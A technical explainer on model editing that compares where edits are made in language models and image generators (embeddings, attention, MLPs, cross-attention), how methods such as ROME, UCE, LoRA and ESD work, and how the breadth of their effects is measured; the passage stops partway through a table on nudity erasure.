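# Where a model is edited and how far the change in behavior spreads

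## Parts of a model, kinds of edit and measures of breadth

Model editing means changing a trained neural network by altering some of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that it answers a question differently, gains a skill or loses the ability to produce something. The choice of weights affects how far the change spreads. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, trained the image generator Stable Diffusion to stop imitating Van Gogh. When they updated only the modules that feed the prompt into the image network, the style disappeared from pictures whose prompt named Van Gogh, and other artists' styles barely changed. When they instead trained the network's other weights, pictures in many other styles also lost elements of Van Gogh's style.

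The location of an edit is the set of weights it may change, described by type of module and by layer. Its breadth is the range of inputs on which it alters the output, whether or not the change is wanted there. A broad edit is sometimes desirable, as when removing nudity from an image generator, because the edit must also affect prompts that never mention nudity. But an edit that corrects a university's address should leave the addresses of nearby institutions unchanged. Edits that differ in location often also differ in training examples, size of update, number of weights and training procedure, which makes many comparisons harder to interpret than they appear.

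### Inside a transformer layer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector for each one in a table, the embedding. A stack of layers then works on these vectors. Every position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, write a layer as three steps:

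$$a = \mathrm{MHA}(\mathrm{LN}(r)), \qquad f = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(r + a)), \qquad r_{\text{next}} = r + a + f$$

Here $r$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer, $r_{\text{next}}$ is the stream as it leaves, LN rescales each vector, MHA is self-attention with several "heads" running in parallel, and MLP is the feed-forward module. Because each layer only adds to the stream, the final vector is the starting vector plus every $a$ and every $f$. The model turns that sum into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the scores determine the probabilities of the next token.

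Self-attention is the only part of the layer that moves information between positions. With $x$ for the normalized stream and $d_k$ for the width of a key,

$$Q = xW_Q, \quad K = xW_K, \quad V = xW_V, \quad \mathrm{MHA}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) V\, W_O$$

The module compares the query at one position with the keys at all positions (in a GPT-style model, only that position and earlier ones), turns the matches into proportions that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. So $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which positions the module reads from, $W_V$ determines what information it can take from them, and $W_O$ writes the result into the stream.

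The MLP handles each position separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \left(\mathrm{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{up}}\right) W_{\text{down}}$$

SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The columns of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ respond to patterns in $x$. Each row of $W_{\text{down}}$ is a vector that the MLP adds to the stream in proportion to how strongly the matching pattern is present. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed this gated form, and *Prox* (2026) still describes it as the most widely adopted gated design, with Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral as examples. Much of the evidence on editing facts comes from older models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, whose MLPs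 have two matrices and no gate. The second matrix, $W_{proj}$, serves as the down projection.

Zhu and colleagues' models accept images as well as text. A vision encoder and a small projector convert each image into vectors, which join the text in the sequence and pass through the same layers.

### Inside an image generator

Stable Diffusion follows the latent diffusion design, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. It has three networks. A transformer text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token. A U-Net, which shrinks its input through several stages and then enlarges it again, removes noise from a compressed version of the image. A decoder turns the result into pixels. In Rombach and colleagues' text-to-image model, the compressed version has one-eighth the height and width of the image.

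In training, the program adds random noise $\epsilon$ to a compressed image and the U-Net learns to predict that noise from the noisy image $z_t$, the noise level $t$ and the encoded prompt $\tau(y)$:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y))\|_2^2\,\right]$$

Generation starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

Convolutions, which combine the features of neighboring patches, make up much of the U-Net. Between them sit blocks that contain self-attention, an MLP and cross-attention. In the self-attention of these blocks, queries, keys and values all come from the image. Cross-attention takes its queries from the image features $\varphi(z_t)$ and its keys and values from the prompt:

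$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t), \quad K = W_K\,\tau(y), \quad V = W_V\,\tau(y)$$

Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, point out that the text features enter the network only through these key and value matrices. Everything else in the U-Net gets the text second-hand. (It does get it, though: after the first cross-attention layer, every later convolution works on features that the prompt has already shaped.)

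Kumari and colleagues divide the U-Net weights into cross-attention, self-attention and the rest, and report that cross-attention makes up 5% of all parameters. Comparing cross-attention with all the other weights therefore also means comparing a small set with a much larger one.

Each set of weights takes in something different:

| Weights | Input |
|---|---|
| Embedding | The identity of a token |
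| Self-attention: query, key, value | The residual stream, or the image features, at each position |
| Self-attention: output | Values averaged across positions |
| MLP: gate and up | The residual stream at one position |
| MLP: down | The activations left after the gate, at one position |
| Cross-attention: query | Image features |
| Cross-attention: key and value | The encoded prompt |
| Convolutions | Image features in a small neighborhood |

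### Ways to change the weights

Fine-tuning continues training on new examples by gradient descent, and it can be restricted to some of the weights by freezing the rest. Kumari and colleagues did this to teach Stable Diffusion new objects from as few as four photographs. They first trained the whole U-Net and measured the relative change in each layer's weights, $\|\theta' - \theta\| / \|\theta\|$. The cross-attention layers changed most, so they then trained only the key and value matrices in those layers, plus the embedding of a placeholder word when the object was personal, such as the user's own dog.

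The change spread beyond its target even though the edited part of the model was so small. After training on pictures of a "moongate", a circular garden gate, the model drew moongate-like shapes when the prompt asked for a photo of a moon. Kumari and colleagues mostly fixed this by adding 200 real images with captions similar to the target's to the training data. The trainable weights were the same in both runs, so the difference came from the data.

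Closed-form editing does without gradient descent. It treats one weight matrix as a linear map, lists the outputs that certain inputs ought to give, and solves for the matrix that comes closest. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, apply it to the key and value matrices of cross-attention. Their method, UCE, takes a set $E$ of concepts to edit, with text vectors $c_i$ and desired outputs $v_i$, and a set $P$ of concepts to preserve. With $W_0$ for the matrix before the edit, it looks for the $W$ that minimizes

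$$\sum_{i \in E} \|W c_i - v_i\|^2 \; + \; \sum_{j \in P} \|(W - W_0)\, c_j\|^2$$

The solution is

$$W = \left(\sum_{i \in E} v_i c_i^\top + W_0 \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^\top\right)\left(\sum_{k \in E \cup P} c_k c_k^\top\right)^{-1}$$

To erase an artist, the editor sets $v_i$ to the old matrix's output for a generic substitute such as "art". The computation takes less than a minute. An earlier method, TIME, uses the general penalty $\lambda\|W - W_0\|_F^2$ instead of the second sum. That penalty resists change equally in all directions, and the UCE paper warns that an edit making doctors female could then make teachers female too. *Empty SPACE* (2026), a later method in this family, solves the problem iteratively to produce a sparse matrix.

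Closed-form methods can edit different parts of a network. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lists one, ReFACT, that updates the text encoder. Meng and colleagues use similar algebra to make a rank-one edit to a single MLP matrix in a language model.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ of size $d \times k$ and trains an addition to it:

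$$W_0 + \Delta W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}$$

The rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original. A constant factor $\alpha/r$ scales $BA$. In GPT-3, where $d$ is 12,288, a square matrix has about 151 million entries and a rank-4 adapter for it has 98,304. After training, the user can permanently add the scaled $BA$ to $W_0$, which gives an ordinary weight matrix of the original size.

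An adapter is a form of update, not a location. Hu and colleagues note that LoRA can apply to any subset of a network's weight matrices, but in their own experiments they adapted only attention weights and froze the MLPs. Zhu and colleagues attached LoRA only to the MLPs when they tested it against other ways of limiting forgetting. MACE, an erasure method for image generators, combines two forms of update. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), it trains LoRA adapters for individual concepts and then fuses them by a closed-form step. A finding about LoRA bears on location only when the reader knows which matrices carried the adapters, and a fair test of the adapter itself compares it with full training of those same matrices.

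### Measures of breadth

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records for testing edits to facts. Each record contains a false statement that the edit should make the model produce. The statement is false so that the model cannot have learned it beforehand. In record 1067, the edit changes the location of Gazi University's headquarters from Ankara to Glasgow, using only the prompt "The headquarters of Gazi University is in".

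Efficacy is tested on that same prompt. The edit passes if the model now gives Glasgow a higher probability than Ankara, and the efficacy score is the share of records that pass. Generalization applies the same comparison to two paraphrases, one of which is "Gazi University is headquartered in". For specificity, the record has ten neighborhood prompts about other organizations based in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent and the football club Gençlerbirliği. The model must still give Ankara a higher probability than Glasgow on these prompts. Meng and colleagues chose neighbors that share the old answer because the model represents them similarly to the edited subject, so their answers are the most likely to change with it.

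All three scores compare the probabilities of two answers, so an edit passes with Glasgow at 2% and Ankara at 1%, even if the model would actually continue with a third word. Partly for this reason, the record also includes open-ended prompts, such as one about the restaurants around the university's headquarters, where the generated text should reflect the new city without a direct question about it. The paraphrases all go from the subject to the place, so they don't test whether an edit also works in reverse. Meng and colleagues found that their edits work in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the reverse statement need separate edits.

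An older benchmark, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), shows how much the choice of test inputs matters. One of its records sets the year in which the Panzer 58 tank entered service, offers one rephrased question, and then checks specificity with a question about the end of the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike. Hardly any edit to a tank would disturb that. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned a single MLP matrix of GPT-2 XL and scored the result on both datasets:

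| GPT-2 XL | Specificity on zsRE | Specificity on CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 24.2% | 78.1% |
| After fine-tuning one MLP matrix | 23.2% | 40.4% |

On zsRE the method looks harmless. On CounterFact it changes the answer for a large share of the neighbors. (The unedited model scores below 100% because it gets many of the facts wrong to begin with, so only the drop counts.)

Held-out forgetting is the loss of performance on tasks unrelated to the edit. The Gazi record has no test for it, and measuring it requires running the model on such tasks before and after the edit. Zhu and colleagues do this for models that learn new skills, using eight benchmarks that include reading charts, diagrams and scanned documents. They report the average change from the original model, with negative values for a loss. This average is coarse, and a chart-reading score would probably not change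 even if an edit made the model place every institution in Ankara in Glasgow.

Image generators have looser counterparts to these measures. The target concept takes the place of the edited fact, and efficacy is how rarely a classifier or a human judge still finds the concept in the output. To test object erasure, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues generated 500 pictures for each of ten classes, ran them through an image classifier, and compared accuracy on the erased class with accuracy on the other nine. They also tested paraphrases by erasing descriptions like "Parisian Iron Lady" and then asking for the Eiffel Tower by name.

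Specificity concerns the surrounding concepts, such as other artists when the target is one artist. A common measure is LPIPS, a perceptual distance between the pictures that the old and new models draw from the same prompt and starting noise. For general ability, researchers use everyday captions from the COCO photo dataset and a CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its caption. LPIPS can rise while the CLIP score barely moves, because pictures can change and still fit their captions. After UCE had erased 50 artists, LPIPS on COCO captions was 0.22, up from 0.05 after one artist, while the CLIP score was 31.22, compared with 31.32 for the original model.

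Some prompts imply a concept without naming it, and whether a change in the output on these prompts counts as generalization or damage depends on the purpose of the edit. The I2P benchmark has 4,703 prompts that tend to bring out inappropriate images, many with no explicit wording, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 pictures with exposed body parts from them. If the edit is meant to erase nudity, a change on these prompts is generalization. If it is meant only to stop imitation of one painter by name, the same kind of change on prompts that merely call for swirling brushwork could well count as damage.

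### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing, an influential method for choosing where to edit facts in a language model. It is meant to identify which internal activations (the vectors a model computes as it processes a prompt) carry the information behind an answer, such as "Seattle" for the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher stores the activations at every token and layer.
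2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, "Space Needle", and the probability of Seattle falls.
3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but at one token and one layer the researcher puts the stored clean activation back and lets the later layers compute from there.
4. The researcher repeats the third run for every token and layer.

Let $P$ be the probability of the right answer in the clean run, $P_*$ the probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,h}$ the probability in the run that restores activation $h$. The total effect of the corruption is $P - P_*$, and the indirect effect of $h$ is $P_{*,h} - P_*$. Over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL got right, the noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. The average total effect was therefore about 18.5 percentage points, which is how much restoring an activation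 would have to raise the average probability to fully reverse the drop.

The result depends on how strong the noise is and how many layers are restored at once. Meng and colleagues set the noise at three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. With noise a third as strong, the total effect was too small to show which activations mattered. To separate MLPs from attention, they restored the output of only one type of module, and found that restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect. They therefore restored ten neighboring layers at a time, so a peak at "layer 17" in an MLP trace represents a band of about a fifth of the model's 48 layers. A trace doesn't change the weights. It shows where information passes while the model computes an answer, which may not be the best place to edit.

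## What an update to each part can reach

To predict how far an edit will spread, it helps to look at the input each weight matrix receives. Write the input as a column $x$, so that the matrix outputs $Wx$. If an edit adds $D$ to the matrix, the output becomes

$$(W + D)x = Wx + Dx$$

and $Dx$ is the whole of the immediate change. For a rank-one edit, $D = u\,a^\top$, where $a$ is the input direction and $u$ the output direction:

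$$Dx = (a \cdot x)\,u$$

The edit adds the same vector $u$ to the matrix's output for every input, scaled by the input's overlap with $a$. If an input is at right angles to $a$, its output doesn't change. How broadly the edit directly changes outputs therefore depends on which inputs reach the matrix and how much they overlap with $a$.

Fine-tuning follows the same rule at each step. For a single training input $x_0$, the gradient with respect to $W$ is $g\,x_0^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. A plain gradient step of size $\eta$ adds $-\eta\, g\,x_0^\top$ to $W$, which changes the output for another input $x$ by $-\eta\,(x_0 \cdot x)\,g$. Real training sums many such terms, and optimizers such as Adam rescale them entry by entry, so the final $D$ has a less simple form. Even so, one training example has a different $x_0$ at each location (a token, an encoded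 prompt, a patch of image features), so it can cause a narrow change at one location and a broad change at another.

This leads to a prediction for each part:

| Weights | Inputs that should share the change | Inputs it should miss |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding row | All texts with the token | Paraphrases without the token |
| Cross-attention: key and value | Prompts with similar encodings | Prompts that only imply the concept |
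| U-Net: self-attention and convolutions | Pictures with similar features, under any prompt | Pictures without those features |
| Language model: query and key | Texts with similar pairs of positions | Texts where the relative matches stay the same |
| Language model: value and output | Positions that read similar content | Positions that read other content |
| Language model: gate and up | Positions with similar stream vectors | Positions with unrelated stream vectors |
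| Language model: down | Positions where the same patterns are active, such as mentions of one subject | Positions with other active patterns |

### Embeddings

Looking up a token amounts to multiplying the embedding table by a vector with a one at that token's entry and zeros elsewhere. The vectors for two different tokens have an overlap of exactly zero. A change to one token's row therefore does nothing to a text without that token, and it acts on every text that has it, whatever the token means there. (GPT-2 also uses its embedding table to score output tokens, so in that model an edited row changes how readily the model produces the token as well.)

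Some recent models have a second table, which stores vectors for short runs of tokens called n-grams. At each position, the model looks up the n-grams that end there and feeds their vectors into the computation. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) names DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as examples and tests whether such a table can hold edited facts. On CounterFact, fine-tuning the entries at the subject gave an efficacy of 99.0% and lowered specificity only from 86.8% to 85.2%, but generalization was 59.1%. The paper's own method first has the model write several phrasings of each fact, then updates the n-grams of all of them together. Generalization rose to 97.0%, and specificity was again 85.2%. Both methods edit the same table. The extra phrasings probably explain much of the gain, though the methods also compute the update differently.

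*User as Engram* (2026) reports the same weakness on a smaller scale. Across four facts, after a fact was written at one phrasing, the model answered correctly on an average of half of the five other phrasings tested. Whether the edit carried over depended on shared n-grams. It reached paraphrases that ended in the same tokens as the trained phrasing, but did not carry over between "I love the spice" and "my favorite spice is". Writing the fact at all five phrasings made every one of them work, but took five times as many writes.

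An edit can affect unrelated text through the same mechanism. Changing the entry for "of Alex" changes the model's input wherever "of Alex" appears. Short and common n-grams are the riskiest to edit, and Cai and colleagues penalize changes to them more heavily.

### Cross-attention and the rest of the U-Net

The key and value matrices of cross-attention receive only the encoded prompt. Editing them therefore changes the keys and values for a given prompt by the same amount at every denoising step, whatever the starting noise. Two prompts share this change to the extent that their text vectors overlap.

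That makes the edit specific to a region of text space rather than to a single word, as in the leak from "moongate" to "moon". Kumari and colleagues also warn that training on one particular tortoise plush toy can make every prompt with "plushy" produce that toy. For their protective images, they chose captions whose similarity to the target prompt was above 0.85 in the text encoder's space.

Self-attention and convolutions in the U-Net receive image features. A convolution fits the same algebra because it applies one matrix to every small patch. If an update changes the response to car-like features, it should affect cars in any picture, even if the prompt doesn't mention a car. Gandikota and colleagues illustrate this with two similar pictures of cars, only one of which was generated from a prompt containing the word "car". In the block they examined, cross-attention contributed to the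 car only when the prompt included the word, while self-attention contributed in both pictures. Two pictures and one block are weak evidence, but the pattern is consistent with their Van Gogh result.

They describe cross-attention parameters as depending directly on the prompt's text, but strictly this is true only of the keys and values. The query matrix takes image features as input, so changing it can alter how the prompt affects any image. The output projection falls in between because its input is a blend of values computed from the text, in proportions that depend partly on the image features. Training whole cross-attention modules can therefore change behavior more widely than training only the keys and values.

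### Attention and MLPs in a language model

A language model has no such separation between text and image features. Every matrix in its layers works on the residual stream or on something computed from it, so how far an edit's effect spreads depends on how the vectors lie relative to one another.

Take the query matrix first. With positions as rows, as in the attention formula above, adding $D$ to $W_Q$ changes the score between a reading position $i$ and a source position $j$ by

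$$\Delta s_{ij} = \frac{x_i\, D\, W_K^\top x_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

A query or key edit changes an attention score only when it matches both the position that is attending and the position it attends to. Even then, adding the same amount to all of a position's scores has no effect, because the softmax depends only on the differences between them. The module still outputs a weighted average of the values already in the text, so the edit can make the model attend to a different word, but the module itself can't supply content that none of the values carries.

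Zhu and colleagues use similar reasoning to predict that training self-attention will disturb a model's general behavior less than training its MLPs. But their main setting trains all four attention matrices, including the value and output matrices, which change what the attention module passes on, so they also include a variant that freezes the output projection.

In the MLP, changing the down projection alters the vectors the module writes when a given pattern is active. Changing the gate or up projection alters when and how strongly the module writes those vectors, but not the vectors themselves. Zhu and colleagues expect that freezing the down projection will keep the output distribution steadier, but the algebra only partly supports this. An MLP's inner layer is usually several times wider than the stream (6,400 against 1,600 entries in GPT-2 XL), so the rows of the down projection normally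 span every direction in the stream. In principle, new activations can combine the old rows into almost any output, so freezing makes some outputs harder to reach with a small update but doesn't rule them out.

The down projection suits edits to facts because of the vector it receives at the last token of a subject's name. I'll call this vector the key, the term used in the editing literature, though it is unrelated to the keys in attention.

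When the subject comes first in a sentence, the model processes it before the question, so the key cannot depend on what the question will be. Other changes in wording also have little effect on the key. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) compared keys in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when the same fact appeared as a statement, a question and an instruction. It used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was between 0.88 and 0.92 across the three forms, and about 0.04 between two different subjects. An edit tied to such a key should therefore reach paraphrases and leave other subjects mostly unaffected.

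An edit to one fact about a subject should also affect the answer to every other question about that subject. One matrix can return only one output for one key, so two edits to the same subject conflict, a problem *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) calls a key collision. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) tested this on GPT-J by editing two facts. When both facts concerned the same subject, their keys had a similarity near 1, and the first edit succeeded far less often than when the subjects differed.

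### The ROME update

Meng and colleagues based their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), on this view of the down projection as a memory that returns a value for each key. ROME has three steps.

1. To find the key $k$, ROME puts the subject after 50 random snippets of 2 to 10 tokens and averages the vectors that enter the down projection at the subject's last token.
2. To find the value $v$, it searches by gradient descent for an output vector that makes the model give the new answer. The weights stay fixed during this search. A second term in the loss keeps the model's continuation of "[subject] is a" close to the original, which limits damage to other facts about the subject.
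3. It then changes the matrix so that $k$ produces $v$.

Many matrices satisfy the third step, and ROME picks the one that least disturbs the outputs for other keys. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, state the problem as preserving old outputs while memorizing a new one. Let $C$ be the average of $xx^\top$ over keys $x$ from ordinary text; Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia. The average squared change in the outputs for those keys is $\mathrm{tr}(DCD^\top)$, so the task is to minimize

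$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(DCD^\top) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Dk = v - Wk$$

With a vector $L$ of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint, the derivative is zero when $DC = Lk^\top$. Since $C$ is symmetric, this gives $D = L(C^{-1}k)^\top$. Putting that back into the constraint gives $L$:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + L\,(C^{-1}k)^\top, \qquad L = \frac{v - Wk}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

Any other key $k'$ then receives a fixed fraction of the full change $v - Wk$:

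$$p(k, k') = \frac{k^\top C^{-1}k'}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

A toy example with two-entry keys shows what $C$ does. Let $k = (1, 1)$ and $C = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$, so the first entry tends to be large in ordinary text. Then $C^{-1}k = (0.25, 1)$ and $k^\top C^{-1}k = 1.25$. A neighbor with the key $(1, 0.1)$ receives $(0.25 + 0.1)/1.25 = 0.28$ of the change. Without $C$, it would receive $(1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55$.

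| Key | Fraction without $C$ | Fraction with $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Edited subject, (1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrase, (0.8, 1.1) | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| Neighbor, (1, 0.1) | 0.55 | 0.28 |

Many texts share the first entry, so the update relies mostly on the second, where the paraphrase resembles the edited subject and the neighbor doesn't. The average squared disturbance to ordinary keys falls from 1.25 to 0.80 times the squared size of the full change, but $C$ doesn't reduce the disturbance to every key. For a neighbor with the key $(0.1, 1)$, $C$ raises the fraction from 0.55 to 0.82.

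$C$ can also weaken an edit's effect on paraphrases. A paraphrase with the key $(1, 0.8)$ receives 0.90 of the change without $C$ and 0.84 with it, because its key differs from the edited prompt's in the entry that $C^{-1}$ emphasizes. Liu and colleagues call this the covariance trap. In their experiments on several edits to one subject, switching from a statement to another form of prompt shifted the edited output by about 26.1 on average with $C$ and about 17.4 with the identity matrix in its place. When they added random noise to the output vector, joint edits to one subject withstood up to about 23.3 and isolated edits up to 92.9. A shift of 26 is therefore enough to break a joint edit but should leave an isolated edit intact.

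### The same algebra in cross-attention

UCE, the closed-form method for image generators, solves nearly the same problem for the key and value matrices of cross-attention. For a single edited concept $c$ with the target output $v$, its solution amounts to adding

$$D = (v - W_0c)\,c^\top\,(cc^\top + S)^{-1}, \qquad S = \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^\top$$

to the old matrix $W_0$. Here $S$, built from the preserved concepts, takes the place of $C$. The difference is that UCE doesn't force the edited concept to reach its target exactly; it balances the error there against changes to the preserved concepts. The fraction of the intended change that reaches another text vector $c'$ is

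$$\frac{c^\top S^{-1}c'}{1 + c^\top S^{-1}c}$$

With the numbers from the toy example, the edited concept gets 0.56 of the change, the paraphrase 0.58 and the neighbor 0.16, all smaller than under ROME by the same factor. *Empty SPACE* includes an adjustable weight on the preserved concepts in the objective, and lowering that weight to 0.1 would raise the fractions to 0.93, 0.96 and 0.26. So for a single edit, the softer constraint changes the size of the update but not its direction.

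Results from language models fit this. MEMIT, a successor to ROME that edits many facts at once, uses a soft constraint of the same kind. Gupta and colleagues compared the two on 1,000 single edits, restricting both to one layer. On GPT-2 XL their scores were almost identical, with generalization of 97.9% for ROME and 97.85% for MEMIT, and specificity of 75.3% and 75.2%. On Llama-2 7B, MEMIT generalized less (91.7% against 96.7%) and was slightly more specific (82.8% against 80.8%), as expected from a somewhat smaller update.

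Kumari and colleagues even use the exact constraint in cross-attention. To merge separately trained concepts, they require the new key and value matrices to reproduce the trained outputs for the target words, while changing the outputs for about 1,000 random captions as little as possible. Since the same formula is used in both kinds of model, any difference in breadth between cross-attention edits and MLP edits has to come from the inputs, which are text vectors for cross-attention and activations at a subject's name for the MLP.

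How far an edit spreads also depends on which inputs it is set to preserve. ROME protects whatever is common in Wikipedia text, whereas a UCE user lists the concepts to protect. Gandikota and colleagues erased 10 artists using protection lists of different lengths, then checked 100 artists who were neither erased nor listed. The model's output for those 100 barely changed once the list had at least 500 names. A long enough list evidently also covers directions the model uses for unlisted artists. If the list is empty, UCE falls back on TIME's general penalty.

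### Where the predictions can fail

How much real inputs overlap has to be measured, and averages can hide pairs that overlap heavily. In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) computed the fraction $p(k, k')$ for all pairs among 128 subjects, in models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2 13B. Most values were near zero, and within a model family, larger models had less overlap. But some pairs overlapped almost completely. In the first layer of GPT-J, the fraction was 1.00 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, and also for Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. At that layer, an edit to one member of either pair would carry over in full to the other.

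These pairs weaken the argument of Liu and colleagues that ROME's covariance matrix is unnecessary because different subjects already have keys at nearly right angles. Two subjects picked at random may have such keys, but the neighbors in specificity tests are less likely to. Hu and colleagues also got a different result for the raw keys. In the last layer of two Llama-3 models, they found no tendency towards right angles until they rescaled the keys using $C$. Liu and colleagues found this tendency without rescaling, but in a method that edits early to middle layers, so the choice of layer may explain the difference.

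Small overlaps can also add up. Each edit passes a fraction of its change to an untouched fact, and after many edits the total change to that fact is the sum of these fractions. Hu and colleagues offer this as the reason ROME and MEMIT can ruin a model after dozens or hundreds of successive edits.

The algebra is also limited because $Dx$ describes the change at only one layer, and the rest of the network then transforms it. Later attention layers can copy the change to other positions, and later MLPs can amplify or cancel it. We therefore can't tell from $Dx$ alone whether a neighbor that receives 0.28 of an edit will switch its answer completely or keep its old one because the change is too small to alter which of two candidates scores higher.

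Each denoising step in an image generator starts from the previous step's result, so a change that enters through the keys and values soon alters the image features that every other module receives. Image generators also commonly run the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and push the picture away from the empty-prompt prediction. If an edited direction overlaps with the encoding of the empty prompt, the edit will affect every picture made this way, even though it changed only the weights applied to the text encoding.

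## Image models compared: cross-attention, other U-Net weights and word embeddings

If the arithmetic is right, the effect of an edit to the cross-attention weights, which process the prompt, should depend on the prompt's wording, while the effect of an edit to the rest of the U-Net should depend on the image being generated. Researchers have tested this mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model that was still used in concept-erasure papers in late 2026. The comparisons started with Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method that Gandikota and colleagues used to remove Van Gogh's style.

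### One objective and two sets of weights

ESD needs no pictures of the thing it removes. The user gives a short description $c$, such as "Van Gogh", and the original model supplies the training signal. The aim is a new distribution over pictures, in which a picture becomes less likely the more strongly the original model connects it with $c$:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

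Here $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights, $\theta$ for the edited weights and $\eta$ for the strength of the erasure. By Bayes' rule, $P(c \mid x)$ is proportional to $P(x \mid c)/P(x)$ for a fixed $c$, so the gradient of the log of the right-hand side is

$$\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\left(\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x \mid c) - \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x)\right)$$

A diffusion model's noise prediction is proportional to the negative of such a gradient. Swapping predictions for gradients gives a target for the edited model:

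$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)\right]$$

The term in brackets is how much the prompt changes the prediction. Ordinary generation adds a multiple of this change, while ESD trains the model to subtract a multiple of it. At $\eta = 1$, the target is as far from the no-prompt prediction as the original model's prediction with the prompt, but on the opposite side.

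Each training step has three parts:

1. The model in training generates a partly denoised picture $z_t$ from the prompt $c$.
2. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise twice, once with $c$ and once without a prompt, and the formula combines the two predictions.
3. A gradient step moves the new model's prediction for $c$ closer to the target. The loss, which *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes out in full, is the squared error between the two.

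This loss includes only the prompt $c$ and has no term to preserve behavior on other prompts, so the effect on them depends heavily on which weights are trained. Gandikota and colleagues defined two variants: ESD-x, which trains the cross-attention modules, and ESD-u, which trains everything else in the U-Net. A number after the name gives the strength, so ESD-u-3 means $\eta = 3$, and a name without a number means $\eta = 1$. Both variants use the Adam optimizer for 1,000 steps, with one picture per step and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. With the target and settings held constant, comparing the variants isolates the effect of location fairly well, although the two sets of weights also differ greatly in size.

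### Artistic styles

For styles, the comparison between the two variants is only visual. In the sample pictures, ESD-u removes traits of Van Gogh's style from other artists' pictures, and ESD-x mostly doesn't. Gandikota and colleagues then tested ESD-x in a user study covering five contemporary artists and artistic topics, among them Thomas Kinkade and Kelly McKernan. The 13 participants saw five real works by an artist and one more image, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it.

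| Further image | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Real work by the same artist | 3.85 |
| Real work by a similar artist | 3.16 |
| Imitation by the original model | 3.21 |
| Imitation after ESD-x erased this artist | 1.12 |
| Imitation after ESD-x erased a different artist | 2.92 |

The rating for the erased artist fell by 2.09 points, almost to the bottom of the scale. For other artists it fell by 0.29, and the 95% margins of the two averages (±0.15 before and ±0.18 after) overlap slightly. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the generation process without changing the weights, did worse on both, with 2.00 for the erased artist and 2.50 for the others. Changing fewer weights therefore doesn't by itself make the effect narrower.

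The results are less clear-cut for LPIPS, the perceptual distance between the old and new pictures. Across ten artists, erasure changed the target artist's pictures by 0.31 to 0.47 and other artists' pictures by 0.15 to 0.26. For Van Gogh, the two figures were 0.35 and 0.23. ESD-x altered the other artists' pictures quite a lot, but the user study suggests most of these changes left the style recognizable.

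Neither test included ESD-u. The claim that ESD-u interferes more with other styles therefore rests on the sample pictures, which are persuasive but few.

### Nudity

Nudity gives the two variants a test with numbers on both sides. Gandikota and colleagues trained the model on the single word "nudity" and then ran a pair of classifiers on pictures from each category of I2P prompts, many of which aren't explicit. These are the average probabilities of unsafe content:

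| Category of prompt | Before | ESD-x-3 | ESD-u-3 |
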